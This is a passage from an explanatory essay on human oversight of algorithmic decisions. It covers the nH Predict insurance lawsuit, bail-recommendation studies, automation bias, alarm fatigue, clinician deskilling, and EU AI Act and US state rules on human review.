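The allegation about targets matters most for human oversight. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the tool's projected days. Suppose the target applied to a coordinator's average, and she had 100 patients with projected stays of 20 days each. She could allow 20 extra days in total. That would let her overrule the tool for any one patient, but if ten patients each needed another five days, she would miss the target unless she sent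 others home earlier than projected.

The complaint's "90 per cent error rate" is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to the same complaint. Patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so nobody can tell from this figure how often the other refusals were wrong.

Official figures have a similar limitation but cover far more appeals. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspectors (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. It found that patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals across 19 insurers, and that the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals appealed. The insurers therefore reversed at least 17 per cent of all refusals. Among appealed refusals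 issued by naviHealth, they reversed 97 per cent.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If that is right, these figures are not evidence about the tool, and physicians made these refusals without its help. Insurers still reversed almost every refusal that a patient challenged. Some appeals may have succeeded because of new documents, but having a doctor make the decision does not seem to have protected patients much.

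The court has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims, but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and the staff's incentives, but not its source code. The order also mentions a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company began using both together, the rise can't show how much the tool contributed.

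UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials on 4 September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), where it also noted that the court had not yet allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to request this permission. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

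### Recommendations and blame

People sometimes follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Only a bail judge's mistaken releases come to light, so she risks more blame for releasing people than for jailing them. If she follows a recommendation to release someone, she can put part of any blame on the recommendation.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky's law to separate this effect from the effect of the prediction itself. Kentucky already scored defendants from 0 to 24, and judges saw whether each one was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

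The highest moderate score was 13 and the lowest high score was 14, so defendants on either side of the line were much alike. After the law, judges became more lenient towards defendants just below the line and did not change towards those just above it. Albright's abstract gives the increase in lenient decisions as 30 to 40 per cent, while *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about the study, gives it as 50 per cent. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that the legislature now shared the blame for a bad release. Judges may also just have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, but under either explanation they were not responding to a prediction.

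The threshold formula for treating a patient also applies to blame. Suppose a judge rates the harm to herself at 10 if someone she releases offends, and at 2 if she needlessly jails someone. She should release defendants whose risk is below 2/(2 + 10), or about 17 per cent. If the recommendation halves her share of the blame for an offence, the 10 becomes 5 and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 5), or about 29 per cent. She then releases more people, although her estimates of their risk haven't changed.

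Public scrutiny can instead push reviewers towards following the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, although an improvement might have been expected because most judges' overrides had turned out badly in the same team's earlier study. An organisation that wants better overrides therefore has to hold its reviewers responsible for wrongly following the model as well as for wrongly departing from it.

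### Trust, fatigue and lost skill

Reviewers can trust a machine too much even when they have nothing to fear. De-Arteaga and colleagues define automation bias as following a tool despite having information that would show it to be wrong. People may fail to act because no warning appeared, or act on a warning they should have doubted. Complex tasks and time pressure can make this worse. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

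Too many warnings cause alarm fatigue. Most sepsis alarms are false, even with the improved version of Epic's model. Suppose a nurse gets 20 alarms in a shift, of which 4 are real, and each takes 10 minutes to check. Checking them all would take over three hours. If she has time for only half and can't tell which are real, she will miss two real cases on average. Raising the alarm threshold or hiring another nurse might help, but telling her to be more careful would not give her more time.

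A reviewer can also lose the skill she needs to catch errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this does not prove that the doctors lost skill, but a loss of that size would matter. The risk also makes Allegheny's result less reassuring for the future, because workers hired after the tool arrived have never had to decide without it.

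Airlines deal with this partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time. A county could similarly hide the score for a random sample of reports. Its staff would get practice, and the county could check whether they still did the job well without the score.

When a reviewer fails, she may take the blame for the whole system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. When the Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but the company had given her the dull job of supervising a car that nearly always drove itself. Anyone who designs such a job should expect people's attention to wander.

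### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to high-risk systems. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says this category probably includes VioGén, because police use it to assess who may become a victim of crime. Article 14 first requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the user organisation to carry out, or both.

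The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do. The second column suggests what that could mean for a Spanish police officer.

| The overseer must be able to | For an officer using VioGén |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Know how often women at each level come to harm, and spot a level that contradicts the answers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know how rarely colleagues change the level |
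| Interpret the output correctly | Understand that "low risk" does not mean "safe" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the level |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Report a fault and have the system suspended |

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although it allows exceptions in policing and border control. If each person independently misses half of the false matches, a quarter will get past both, but the share could be close to half if both tend to trust the machine in the same cases.

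Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The two articles cover much of what the welfare clerk needed. They do not explicitly guarantee overseers a minimum amount of time, feedback on their past overrides or protection from punishment for disagreeing, though a regulator could read some of this into "support". They also do not specify how an organisation should show that its overseers catch errors.

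None of this is binding yet for high-risk systems. The main duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as policing and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

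Some American states have narrower rules. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026. It requires a medical director to review each case individually before a health plan refuses a claim as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The law does not ban automated recommendations. It might not apply to plans like Lokken's, because the judge in that case held that federal Medicare law overrides several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

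California's 2026 law on dismissals targets employers who let AI alone decide whom to dismiss. Employers can easily comply on paper with rules against relying "solely" or "alone" on a machine by having a manager approve the list. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica report that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using an automated process. A lawsuit alleges that the doctors could refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, which would mean they signed every refusal without time to read the claim.

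### When oversight protects the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green argues that requiring it anyway can do harm. It makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who has the final say, and it lets the agency and the developer blame that person if something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine the plan and reject it.

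Much of the evidence supports him. Most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode a score, and radiologists did not improve on average when they saw an AI's predictions. An agency that assumed its staff would catch a model's errors would usually have been wrong. VioGén's formula was secret, and the officers' power to raise the risk level may have made this secrecy easier to defend.

But the call workers in Allegheny did correct serious errors when nobody else could. Removing them because reviewers fail elsewhere would have left some children in danger. Their review was very different from approving a claim every second. Knight similarly distinguishes a signature from a decision, and argues that a health plan should be able to reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation behind each refusal. The article comes from a company with a commercial interest in such records, but Allegheny's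 experience supports the argument. De-Arteaga's team could not recreate the fault afterwards, and could study it only because they had the scores that workers had actually seen.

Green's test and the defence of human review are therefore compatible, provided that agencies collect the evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing staff false scores for real families would be unethical. But a county could run the same test on past cases, altering some of the scores, and count how many errors its workers catch and how many correct scores they reject. It could repeat the test with half the time per case, or with staff who have never worked without the tool. If the workers catch hardly any errors, the county should not count their approval as a safeguard when it decides whether to keep using the tool.
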